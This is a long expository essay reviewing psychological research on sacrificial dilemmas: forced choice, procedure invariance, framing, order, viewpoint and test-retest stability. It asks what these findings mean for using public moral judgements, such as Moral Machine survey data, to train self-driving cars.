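Equal treatment is an ambiguous answer. It could mean that the car ignores who the potential victims are and follows a neutral rule, such as staying on course, which seems to be what Bigman and Gray intended. It could also mean that the car chooses at random. Paulo and colleagues point out that people might reject equality if it were described that way in a survey, because a random choice would kill the larger group about half the time. Only 0.3% of respondents preferred to save fewer people, which suggests that hardly anyone wants that outcome. Other respondents may have chosen equal treatment to avoid making the decision, and would have left it to experts if the survey had offered that option.

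This ambiguity is serious in the question about numbers. In the first study, 39.7% wanted the car to treat the larger and smaller groups equally. Some of them may have wanted it to ignore the numbers. Others may have thought they were voting to save the larger group, since the usual reason for saving five people rather than one is that each life counts equally. An engineer can't turn the answer into an instruction without knowing which they meant.

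A new option can also change how people choose between the old ones. In the attraction effect, which psychologists first studied in consumer choices, adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes more people choose A. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) finds that the strength of the effect varies in ethical decisions, and that differences in how individuals rank the features of the options explain part of the variation. So a designer who adds a third answer to a dilemma can't assume that it will draw equally from the other two.

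### Setting a different task

Researchers can also ask about the same two acts in different ways, such as having people rate each act, choose the better one, or supply a number that would make the two equally good. Procedure invariance is the principle that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same pattern of judgements. For example, someone who chooses act A over act B should also rate A higher.

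*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) tested this principle in six studies with 719 participants in total. The dilemmas compared two ways of killing one person to save others. In one, the killer uses direct violence and saves many people. In the other, the killer works indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, and saves only a few. According to a poster about the research, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), there were six such pairs of stories, in which the direct killing usually saved 100 people and the indirect killing saved five.

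In one experiment, 305 people rated how right or wrong the killings in a set of stories were, with higher numbers meaning more right. Some saw only direct killings, which scored 0.13 on average. Others saw only indirect killings, which scored 1.32. A third group saw both versions of each story on the same page and rated direct killing slightly higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.50 for indirect killing. The change between separate and joint viewing was statistically significant, but the final gap was tiny, so it is safer to say that seeing the stories together removed the preference for indirect killing than that it created a preference for direct killing. A likely reason is that the difference between 100 lives and five is obvious only when both numbers are on the page.

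The results were more dramatic when participants had to supply a number. In this task, called matching, the participant fills in one of the two numbers of lives saved so that the two killings are equally acceptable. Suppose a man decides that directly killing one person to save 30 is as acceptable as indirectly killing one to save five. His answer implies that directly killing one to save 100 is more acceptable than indirectly killing one to save five.

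People who chose between the two acts preferred the direct killing in 60% of the pairs, but the answers of people who did the matching task implied that preference in 92%. In a similar comparison, people favoured the direct killing in 53% of the pairs when rating and in 93% when matching. Landy and colleagues then gave 134 students both kinds of task in sessions about two weeks apart. The students favoured the direct killing in 53% of the pairs when they chose or rated, and in 86% when they matched. Some might have changed their minds between sessions, but such changes should go in both directions, whereas this shift was systematic.

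Asking people for a threshold had a similar effect. One group of about 50 people judged whether it would be right to kill one person directly to save 50, and on average said yes in about four of the six stories. Another group of similar size stated how many lives would have to be saved to make the killing right, and their thresholds implied a yes to the first group's question in about five and a half stories.

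Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct their moral judgements on the spot to suit the task and context. The experiments don't rule out another explanation, that people do have a ranking and the matching task fails to capture it. A participant who thinks that no number of lives could justify the violence still has to write one down, much as a Moral Machine user who wants equality still has to click on a side. Even if this explanation is right, a designer needs some independent reason to think that a particular task measures that ranking accurately. Choosing and rating agreed closely in the student experiment (54% and 52%), which is a point in favour of both, but the first experiment had already shown that ratings depend on whether people see the acts together.

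The same problem occurs in medicine, where a survey might inform policy. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, had 500 people across three studies compare pairs of treatments in which one was more effective and the other gave patients a better quality of life. People put more weight on effectiveness when matching than when choosing or rating, and more when they saw the treatments together than one after the other. If a health service used such a survey to automate these decisions, its choice of questionnaire would therefore influence the policy.

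### Text, pictures and virtual reality

The Moral Machine's drawings don't look like a real crash, and people might answer differently if they felt they were in the car. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) tested this at a German university. In the first study, 85 people chose which of two obstacles a car should spare, such as a child, an elderly man or a dog. Half wore virtual reality headsets and had about four seconds to decide, while the others used an ordinary monitor and had no time limit. Everyone saw some trials as a realistic road from the driver's seat and some as plain text on a grey background.

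The decisions hardly changed. Across all conditions, and in a second study with 93 people, participants saved children in about 90% of cases, women in about 60% and the elderly in about 10%. However, the second group valued the elderly more highly in the realistic scenes. This may be because the word "elderly" makes age more noticeable than a picture does, but some participants also found it hard to tell the elderly figures from other adults. Preferences about age were also weaker when people had only 1.2 or 1.6 seconds to respond. They may have misidentified the figures or had no time to think the choice through.

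Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that text and virtual reality largely measure the same thing. That is reasonable for the overall pattern, but their samples were too small to exclude moderate differences. They could rule out a large effect of the headset on preferences about gender, but their results for age were inconclusive. Most participants were students in their early twenties. Earlier studies of classic dilemmas, in which saving more lives means breaking a rule against killing, found large differences between text and virtual reality. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that traffic dilemmas are less sensitive to the format because people mostly have to compare the victims.

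The experiment supports the Moral Machine against the complaint that its pictures are crude, but it does not address the complaint that participants could not choose to treat people equally, because all of its conditions were forced choices.

### Replacing certain death with risk

A realistic-looking scene can still specify, as the Moral Machine did, exactly who will die. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) replaced certain deaths with stated chances of serious injury. Participants imagined that they owned a self-driving car and programmed it for a tunnel in which five pedestrians suddenly appear. The car could hit the wall and endanger its owner, or continue and endanger the pedestrians.

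In the first experiment, 94 people faced five versions in which the owner and the pedestrians ran the same risk, ranging from 10% to 90%. People became less willing to choose the wall as the risk rose. If they had only wanted to minimise injuries, they would have chosen the wall every time, because driving on put five people at the same risk that the wall posed to one.

A second experiment, with 276 people, varied the two risks separately. People were more willing to hit the wall when their own risk was low and when the pedestrians' risk was high, and both effects were large. In a third, 111 people said how much danger the pedestrians had to be in before the car should turn towards the wall. Their average threshold rose with the owner's risk but always stayed below it. When the owner faced a 50% risk, the average threshold was somewhat lower than 50%. Minimising expected injuries alone would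 put the threshold at 10%, since five people at 10% risk have the same expected number of injuries as one person at 50%.

de Melo and colleagues thus show that people adjust their decisions to risk, which the Moral Machine's choices between certain deaths could not reveal. A model could learn the adjustment, but only from a survey that varied the risks.

In a fourth experiment, people were also more likely to choose the wall if others apparently had. The 200 participants read that either most or few people in earlier studies had chosen it, then saw matching decisions by other supposed owners. A designer who wants independent judgements would have to keep that kind of information off the screen.

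### Hypothetical and real choices

None of these participants could actually hurt anyone. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested whether that matters by staging a trolley problem in a laboratory. A student entered a room with two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was harmed, but the students learned this only afterwards.

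Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% let the shock go to the five mice. Another 83 students only read about the situation, and 34% said they would do the same. Students who faced real mice were more willing to harm one to spare five than students who imagined them. The researchers had also given the students ten standard dilemmas. The students' answers predicted what they said about the imaginary mice and how much doubt and discomfort they felt about the real decision, but not what they did with the real mice.

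Both findings call for some caution. On average, students said afterwards that they had been about 55% sure that no shock would come, although the results were the same without the 12 who had been certain. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in another do not show a significant difference between the groups. They tested the difference directly and found no significant difference. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this and say that the experiment was too small for that test. They still think it was large enough to show that standard dilemmas are poor predictors of real behaviour.

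Studies of other kinds of real harm have produced different results. Colman, Gold and Pulford note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had made such comparisons several years earlier. In one of their studies, participants' decisions affected how many charity meals children received. Bostyn and Roets suggest that taking away a benefit may feel different from causing pain, which could explain the different results.

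Bostyn's team later used people instead of mice. According to *Beyond Hypotheticals*, one version of the paper, 438 participants decided whether to let two people receive a real, painful shock or have a third person receive it instead. This time, participants' earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted their choices. Another version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, calls the relationship moderate, while Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls it very modest.

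Each participant faced the same choice twice, and about a third changed their answer the second time, mainly to share the pain out fairly. Bostyn reports that some participants reasoned that two people who suffer together at least have each other. A survey that describes the victims only by their number would miss both considerations. An engineer might also mistake the changed answers for noise, even though many of the people who changed theirs had a moral reason.

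*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) gives more support to hypothetical questions. Dickinson replaced the people on the tracks with money, so a participant's decision about the lever could destroy other participants' one-dollar bonuses. The 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley problems four or five years earlier, and those answers still predicted their new decisions to a statistically significant degree. But losing a dollar is much less serious than losing a life, and a statistically significant predictor can still leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

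It isn't obvious that a car should copy what people do under pressure. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang, also replying to the mouse study, observed that few of us face a trolley problem, though we all judge people who do. If the aim is a car whose decisions the public will accept, then how people judge a decision matters more than what they would do themselves. The experiments with mice, shocks and bonuses measured behaviour, so they don't show whether people would judge a real crash the way they judge one in a survey.

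### Whether contrasts between unrealistic cases are informative

Paulo and colleagues cite Bauman and colleagues (2014) for the objection that psychological research with trolley cases seems to lack external validity, the extent to which a finding holds outside the study that produced it. Participants must ignore information that would matter in real life and accept outcomes that nobody could know in advance.

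The usual defence is that a contrast between two cases can be informative even if neither case is realistic. Many people would turn a trolley towards one person to save five, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Both stories are far-fetched, so lack of realism alone can't explain why people treat them differently, and researchers can try to find out what does. In another comment on the mouse study, Plunkett and Greene made the related argument that trolley cases are meant to uncover processes within people's minds, so it is no great failure if the cases can't be used to predict which individuals will press a button.

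The Moral Machine's main results are also contrasts. Sütfeld and colleagues found that the preference for sparing children over the elderly was about as strong in plain text as in a simulated car, which strengthens the defence in the case of age.

But the defence relies on contrasts that are stable across large populations, and a stable contrast can still depend on the method. A million people who agree when forced to choose may answer differently when they can also choose equal treatment. When Bigman and Gray added that option, the contrast between women and men nearly disappeared. In Landy and colleagues' experiments, people's preference for indirect over direct killing depended on whether they saw the two acts together.

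An engineer also needs to know the size of a difference in people's judgments, while a psychologist may only need to know that it exists. Psychologists can investigate why people distinguish between the lever and footbridge cases knowing only that they do. But to program a car that weighs age against the number of people, someone has to specify how much a difference in age is worth, and that figure could change severalfold with the format of the question and the treatment of ties.

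## How wording, order and viewpoint change the answer

People's answers to a dilemma can change with its wording, the dilemma that came before it, or the person whose place they imagine themselves in, even when the task stays the same. Adding a third option or asking for a number, by contrast, changes the task. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by a change in description or order when the facts of the case stay the same. Wording and order fit that definition fairly easily, but philosophers disagree about whether viewpoint does.

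### How a framing experiment works

Most experiments on wording follow a design by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reproduces in full. Participants imagine a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. One group chooses between a programme that will save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group gets the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people will die. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. In the original 1981 study, 72% of the first group chose the first programme, compared with 22% of the second group.

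Because participants are randomly assigned a version, the two groups should hold similar values, so a gap this wide must come from the wording. With enough participants, even a gap of one percentage point would be statistically significant, though a survey designer could safely ignore it. A gap of 50 points turns a large majority into a small minority. Knowing that wording affects moral judgements is therefore of little use to someone collecting training data unless they also know the size of the effect.

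### "Save" and "kill"

In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) tested how wording affects answers to dilemmas in which one group of people or another had to die. Half the participants read a "kill" wording and half read a "save" wording, with identical outcomes. In the trolley problem, more people agreed to act when they read the "save" wording.

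Such wordings often state only half of each outcome. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* quotes the "save" version from Petrinovich's earlier study, published in 1993. Readers learned that doing nothing would result in "the one innocent person being saved", and had to infer from the rest of the story that the other five would die. The review notes that framing effects in other fields have disappeared once researchers described the problems more fully. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes a trolley study by Kusev and colleagues that stated both options in full, as sacrificing one workman to save five or sacrificing five to save one. Participants were more willing to sacrifice the one when they read this fuller wording. But Kusev's team also replaced the usual yes-or-no question with a choice between the two options, so the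 extra information may not explain the whole change.

If fuller descriptions do remove the effect, surveys can easily avoid it by listing who lives and who dies under each option. There is also some evidence that the effect is weaker than the early studies suggested. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, a preprint designed to fix methodological flaws in earlier framing research, put the trolley problem to 1,040 people and reported no significant difference in their choices.

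McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. They measured the effect as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Experiments that compared separate groups had an average effect of 0.50. However, small studies with weak effects were missing from the literature, and many published results clustered near the threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that journals or researchers had filtered out nonsignificant results. After the team added 93 hypothetical results to stand in for the missing ones, the average fell to 0.22. This correction assumes that the missing results would mirror the published ones, so the true figure is uncertain.

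A standard conversion turns these values into percentages. If half of people favour an option overall, an effect of 0.50 means about 61% favour it under one wording and 39% under the other. An effect of 0.22 means about 55% and 45%. Both gaps are far smaller than the one Tversky and Kahneman found.

The average also depends heavily on a single story, since about 85% of the effect sizes came from the disease problem or a variation on it, in which people choose whether to gamble with others' lives. The Moral Machine's crash dilemmas involve no such gamble, so McDonald and colleagues' average is only weak evidence of how far wording would shift answers to them. The effect was no larger among students than among other people, and about the same size online as in a laboratory, so moving a survey onto a public website would probably not remove it.

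Changing the word people are asked to apply can also change their answers. *Wording effects in moral judgments* reports an experiment in which online participants judged 15 stories using one of four adjectives. They were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". The words mean different things, so this isn't strictly a framing effect, but it can still mislead anyone who merges several surveys into one training set and treats all four words as the same label.

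### The order of the cases

*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) collects results from a range of experiments, most of which tested the effect of order. In one, by Haidt and Baron, a man selling a car lies to the buyer about a manufacturing defect. Participants rated the lie in three versions of the case, with the buyer as a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who began with the stranger, 88% thought it worse to deceive the friend than the stranger, compared with 66% of those who began with the friend.

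In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether experts resist such influences, using 324 philosophers, 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 people outside academia. In two of their pairs of cases, one about oxygen and one about a vest, somebody either takes the equipment from a person or fails to give it to them. The table shows the percentage of each group who judged the act and the omission morally equal.

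| Group | Oxygen, act first | Oxygen, omission first | Vest, act first | Vest, omission first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 21 | 37 | 44 | 33 |
| Other academics | 18 | 34 | 42 | 23 |
| Philosophers | 17 | 29 | 38 | 25 |
| Philosophers with a PhD in ethics | 20 | 29 | 38 | 17 |

The ethicists' shift on the oxygen pair was not statistically significant, but their shift on the vest pair was the largest of any group. Order also affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. In one order, 62% of them agreed that killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect, compared with 46% in the other. Among non-academics, the figures for the same two orders were 46% and 53%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman titled their 2015 follow-up *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. Replacing the public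 with a panel of ethicists would therefore not solve the problem of order.

The order of presentation also had opposite effects in the two pairs of cases. People were more likely to see the act and the omission as equal when the omission came first in the oxygen pair, but when the act came first in the vest pair. A designer correcting for order afterwards would need to know the correction for each case.

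The order in which people read dilemmas affects some verdicts more than others. When Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello varied the order of two trolley cases, 46% or 48% of participants found it acceptable to push a man off a footbridge in front of the trolley, depending on the order, and 94% or 78% found it acceptable to turn the trolley. Order has a larger effect on verdicts about Thomson's looped track, where the trolley stops only because it hits the one man. In a study by Liao and colleagues, 56% of people who had just read the footbridge case denied that diverting the trolley onto the loop was permissible, against 34% of those who had just read the ordinary switch case. The preceding case can therefore determine whether a majority of respondents object to diverting the trolley onto the loop.

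### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument and Demaree-Cotton's reply

The American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used results like these against moral intuitionism, the view that we can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. As Demaree-Cotton sets it out, his argument runs:

1. If our moral intuitions arise in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, then they are not justified without independent confirmation.
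2. If framing affects moral intuitions, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances our moral intuitions are not justified without independent confirmation.

The second step relies on the point that two contradictory verdicts on the same facts cannot both be right. Sinnott-Armstrong says that such intuitions need independent support, not that people should discard them.

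Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but disputes the second. No source of belief is perfect, and we still trust our eyesight even though it is sometimes wrong. A judgement is unreliable only if it is *sufficiently likely* that the person would have judged differently had only the frame changed. Sinnott-Armstrong calls the probability of error "large" but never calculates it.

Demaree-Cotton bases her own estimate on the difference between groups shown different frames. If 90% of people call an act right under one frame and 20% under another, she infers that the frame determines the verdicts of 70% and that the other 30% would judge the same way under either. Across the 30 effects in her survey that she counts as real, the share who would have judged the same way averages 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief isn't justified if the chance of error is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton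 thinks 80% reliability is enough for initial, provisional justification, though she admits that her intuitions about the cut-off are not strong.

She is right that Sinnott-Armstrong's second step is too strong as written, since it would count a judgement as unreliable even if framing changed it only once in a thousand times. But she treats her 80% as a measure of reliability when it measures only resistance to framing, and a judgement that stays the same under every wording can still be wrong. However, a judgement that depends on the frame is wrong under only one of the two frames. If 20% of people switch and each frame is equally common, framing alone accounts for errors in about 10% of judgements.

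The 80% figure also depends on which studies she included. She leaves out experiments that asked people to choose an option or say how they would act, including the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's dilemmas, because choosing is different from judging what is morally right. She observes that such questions seem to produce larger framing effects. Excluding them is reasonable in a debate about moral belief, but the Moral Machine and the kidney survey both collected choices, so the figure may be too optimistic for the data that engineers use.

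Demaree-Cotton also argues that framing effects are probably weaker outside these experiments. In research on non-moral judgements, these effects shrink or vanish when people hold strong attitudes or care personally about the issue, whereas dilemmas are strange cases with no obvious answer. If she is right, everyday moral intuitions are less vulnerable to framing than intuitions about dilemmas, which are the only ones a system like the voting-based car learns from.

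### How many people switch

It is also a mistake to treat the gap between two groups as the share of people whose answer depends on the wording, because the gap is only a minimum. Suppose 60% of one group approve of turning the trolley under a "save" wording and 40% of another group approve under a "kill" wording. This 20-point gap could arise if 20% of people would switch from approval to disapproval and nobody else would change. It could also arise if 50% would switch, with 35% moving from approval to disapproval and 15% moving the other way. The two results are compatible with any amount of switching from 20% to 100%.

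One study in Demaree-Cotton's survey shows how opposite effects in two groups can cancel out when their answers are combined. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich described a person who can save several others by shooting one, and asked whether that person was morally obliged to shoot. Among non-philosophers, 19% said yes when the person was "you" and 53% when the person was "Jim". Among philosophers, 36% said yes to "you" and 9% to "Jim". If an experimenter had combined equal numbers from each group without recording who was a philosopher, about 28% would have said yes to "you" and 31% to "Jim", and the wording would have seemed to make almost no difference.

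Between-subjects experiments show different versions of a dilemma to different people. In a within-subjects design, each participant judges both versions, so researchers can count how many switch and in which direction. They can also find out whether everyone is slightly susceptible or a few people are very susceptible. Demaree-Cotton says the studies available to her could not separate those possibilities. If a designer knew that a fifth of respondents did all the switching, the designer could give those respondents' answers less weight.

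Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing effect this way. They argue that between-subjects designs alone cannot give an accurate estimate of how far framing changes moral judgements, and they conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. This conclusion is narrower than the one Sinnott-Armstrong's original argument was meant to support. He also co-wrote the meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues, which criticises Demaree-Cotton's calculation on similar grounds and finds moral intuitions less reliable than she suggests. The 19 articles it found with within-subjects designs had an average effect of 0.67, which isn't comparable with the 0.50 for separate groups because the two figures have different denominators.

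In a more recent experiment, *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. At first, they gave the two cases different ratings in 62% of the pairs. That is far higher than Demaree-Cotton's 20%, but it counts any difference as an inconsistency. The average difference within a pair was only about one point, so many participants had shifted their opinion slightly without reversing it.

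Within-subjects designs have their own weaknesses. A participant who recognises the second version of a question may make the answers match, which hides the effect. People also give different answers when a question is repeated in the same words, so some of the switching would have happened without a change of frame. To isolate the effect of the frame, an experimenter has to repeat some questions unchanged and subtract the rate of switching on those from the rate on the reframed questions.

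### Evidence and training labels

Neither side in the debate has a principled cut-off for how much error is too much. Sinnott-Armstrong treats an error rate of 45% or 50% as obviously too high, while Demaree-Cotton's figure is 20%. McDonald and colleagues argue that the acceptable rate depends on the stakes, since a mistake that does little harm is easier to tolerate than one that breaks up a family. Demaree-Cotton mentions a reviewer's similar suggestion that important beliefs may have to meet a higher standard. By that reasoning, an intuition about whom a self-driving car should kill ought to meet a very high standard before anyone acts on it alone.

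Training labels differ from single intuitions because nobody acts on one label by itself. A 45% error rate would discredit a single intuition but can be harmless across thousands of labels if the errors are random. However, survey respondents normally all read the same wording, so its influence is systematic. Even the 20% error rate that Demaree-Cotton would accept in a single intuition can change what the machine does if the wording pushes those answers in one direction.

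How often a change in framing would reverse the majority view depends on how evenly people are divided. A shift from 56% to 34% reverses it, but a shift from 94% to 78% does not. Nine of the 30 effects that Demaree-Cotton counts reversed the majority. Three of the nine come from one study with only 25 people in each group, and several concern comparisons or general principles rather than what somebody should do. Even so, the reversals occurred in a set of studies in which, by her estimate, most individual judgements were stable.

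A system that learns weights can go wrong even when the majority still prefers the same option. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that even if framing mostly doesn't change our verdicts, it also changes how strongly we hold them, and that this is in itself a problem for moral philosophy. It would also be a problem for a Bradley–Terry model, which converts the size of a majority into a ratio between scores. If 88% of people preferred one option, its score would be about seven times that of the other. If 66% preferred it, as in the lower of the two results for the car seller, its score would be about twice as high.

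Survey designers can randomise the wording of a dilemma, so that half the respondents read "save" and half read "kill". This makes the result less dependent on one writer's choice of words, but it doesn't make the result correct. If 60% approve under one wording and 40% under the other, the pooled answer is 50%, and there is no reason to think this is more accurate than either figure. If only one wording misleads people, pooling the answers keeps half of the distortion.

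### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

The experiments so far mostly used trolleys, diseases and car sales, but Frank and colleagues ran seven studies on driverless cars, with drawings based on those in the Moral Machine. Participants imagined themselves as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and had to sacrifice either the people in the car or the people in the road. In the first study, with one person on each side, 32.4% of those who imagined being the passenger sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 22.8% of those who imagined being the pedestrian and 30.7% of observers. Participants were somewhat more likely to save the person they imagined being, though about two-thirds of those in the passenger's position still sacrificed themselves.

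The second study reversed the car's default path, so it was heading for a barrier and would have to swerve to hit the pedestrian. This made no significant difference, which is evidence against the idea that participants simply preferred to act or to leave things as they were. The third study added a second passenger, and the effect of time became extreme among people imagining themselves as the pedestrian. Of those who had to answer quickly, 4.3% chose to die, compared with 60.0% of those with more time. Each group had only about 50 people, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

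The fifth study varied whether the passenger sat in the front or back of a self-driving car with no steering wheel, a difference that seems morally trivial. When participants imagined sitting in the front, 18.4% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 44.9% when they imagined sitting in the back. Frank and colleagues think people held the passenger in the "driver's seat" partly responsible, despite having read that the car was autonomous. A model trained on pictures with passengers in the front would learn to sacrifice passengers more often, and nobody would guess from its weights that the seating was the reason.

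Their last study brought 128 people into a Danish laboratory, where each of them judged 28 dilemmas from all three viewpoints. The computer brought back any dilemma that a participant failed to answer in time, so the researchers did not have to exclude slow or hasty respondents as they had online. These are the percentages of decisions that sacrificed the pedestrians:

| Imagined viewpoint | Under time pressure | With time to deliberate |
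|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32.1% | 43.1% |
| Observer | 38.8% | 49.6% |
| Passenger | 54.9% | 57.9% |

Taking the passenger's viewpoint instead of the pedestrian's multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by about 2.9. The odds were 4.6 times as high when the car held four passengers instead of one, and 3.6 times as high when the pedestrians crossed on a red light. Viewpoint had nearly as much influence as some of the features the Moral Machine was designed to measure. The order of presentation had no detectable effect.

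An ambiguous picture may have distorted the results more than any of this. In an earlier study in the series, people were *less* likely to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed on red, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They concluded that participants had probably mistaken the traffic light for the car's, and with a clearer drawing the effect strongly reversed. The Moral Machine also used drawings to show whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

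Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, looked for the point at which people stop protecting themselves. In their first experiment, 325 people, mostly young women, each took one of the same three viewpoints and decided whether a car should kill its one passenger or one, two, five or ten pedestrians. At every group size, imaginary passengers were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger and imaginary pedestrians the most willing, with a clear difference between them. But in all three groups, willingness rose with the number of pedestrians. With five or more pedestrians, an overwhelming majority of those imagining themselves as pedestrians or observers wanted the car to sacrifice its passenger. Across the experiments, most participants preferred to save several other people over themselves, whichever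 role they had.

In a final experiment, Mayer and colleagues tested whether people had said this to look good. They used an indirect questioning technique meant to reduce that temptation, and found no sign that it explained the result. None of their participants was in any danger, however, and the paper cites earlier research by Bonnefon and colleagues in which people approved of cars that minimise deaths but were unwilling to buy one.

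When one life is at stake on each side, the answer depends a good deal on who the respondent imagines being. But most people agree from every position when one group is much larger, so a rule to save the larger group would depend little on the viewpoint the survey assigned. A survey can't avoid the influence of viewpoint by assigning none. In Frank and colleagues' online studies, observers answered much like passengers, and the researchers suspect this is because most participants often used cars. They warn that a representative American sample would probably overrepresent the passenger's viewpoint.

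### Deciding which influences are irrelevant

Calling viewpoint a bias assumes that it ought to make no difference. Sinnott-Armstrong believes this about the change from "John" to "you". In one experiment by Nadelhoffer and Feltz, that change cut the share of people who thought turning the trolley was permissible from 90% to 65%. Demaree-Cotton disagrees because readers who are told that the agent is "you" know a lot about the agent's motives, abilities and likely distress afterwards, and she thinks such facts can bear on whether the act is right. Her explanation does not easily account for the case of Jim, where the same change of wording shifted the judgments of philosophers and non-philosophers in opposite directions, unless the two groups drew very different conclusions about themselves.

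In dilemmas about driverless cars, the roles of the people in the crash are separate from the role the survey respondent imagines having. Germany's ethics commission held that a car must not sacrifice people who did not create the risk, such as pedestrians, to save the passengers who did. Respondents can take that into account from any viewpoint. It is harder to see why a pedestrian's life should be worth more because the respondent is imagining being the pedestrian. Yet many people think we may give our own lives some extra weight. If they are right, an imaginary passenger and an imaginary pedestrian could disagree without either being mistaken, and the designer would have to decide whose answer the car should follow. Using only observers, or equal numbers of passengers, pedestrians and observers, would itself be a moral choice about whose interests count.

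Similar doubts arise about order and wording. Someone who has just refused to push a man off a footbridge may notice, when they reach the looped-track case, that diverting the trolley would again mean using a man's body to stop it. The earlier case has then given them a reason for their later answer, which might be the better one. Some researchers also argue that supposedly equivalent descriptions convey different information. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics would have to show this case by case, and that wording effects still reveal unreliability wherever the descriptions really are equivalent.

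Researchers could ask the public which features matter, and some evidence suggests that these answers are steadier. In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about whether a property of a case was morally relevant. However, a worrying proportion of participants rejected statements about relevance that intuitionists regard as self-evident. Dabbagh offers an explanation for this disagreement that is less damaging to intuitionism. A designer who used such a survey to choose which influences to remove from the training data would still have to decide what to do about the people who disagreed.

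## How often people change their own answers

Researchers measure how often people change their answers by asking them the same question twice and comparing the answers. Psychologists call this test-retest measurement.

Researchers usually report how consistent people's answers are as a correlation, which is 1 if the first answers predict the second perfectly and 0 if they don't predict them at all. By convention, 0.70 or more is adequate. But a correlation doesn't show how many people changed sides. If everyone's rating moved two points towards disapproval, the correlation would still be 1, even though people who had mildly approved would now disapprove.

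Boerstler and colleagues use a more direct measure called response stability, which is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match their most frequent answer. Someone who sees the same two kidney patients ten times and picks the same one eight times scores 80%. That is less consistent than it sounds, because the score can't fall below 50% when there are two options. A person who tossed a coin each time would average about 62% over ten showings, since one patient would usually be picked more often by chance. Two answers drawn at random from the 80% scorer's ten would conflict 36% of the time.

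### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, gave 122 adults the same five sacrificial dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart. Each person's average across the dilemmas correlated at 0.66 between the two sessions, and the researchers described people's judgements as highly consistent. However, someone who approved of two sacrifices in the first session and two different ones in the second would count as perfectly consistent by this measure, despite having reversed four of the five verdicts.

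*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2023) examined each dilemma separately. The researchers gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six stories in which somebody could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle, and answered again six to eight days later. Each participant read the stories in the same order both times, so a change of order can't explain the results. The researchers changed only the characters' names, to make the repetition harder to notice.

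The average correlation was again 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average, and 14% crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. Six to eight days later, 241 people completed a third wave. The correlation with the previous wave was 0.74, and 12% of the ratings switched sides.

Between the first two waves, 20% of participants switched sides on a dilemma labelled "Gas", 10% on the footbridge case and 8% on one labelled "Transplant". The transplant case had the fewest switches but a correlation of only 0.61, probably because most people's ratings were so similar that small changes could alter their rank order.

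In *Fallible but improvable*, people gave different ratings to morally equivalent cases 62% of the time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants gave different ratings 49% of the time when they rated the same case again. The two studies used different cases and scales, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a good part of the 62% may have been ordinary inconsistency rather than an effect of framing.

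In the first two waves, 46% of participants never switched sides, 33% switched on one dilemma, 16% on two and about 5% on three or more, so a designer couldn't fix the problem by dropping a few erratic respondents.

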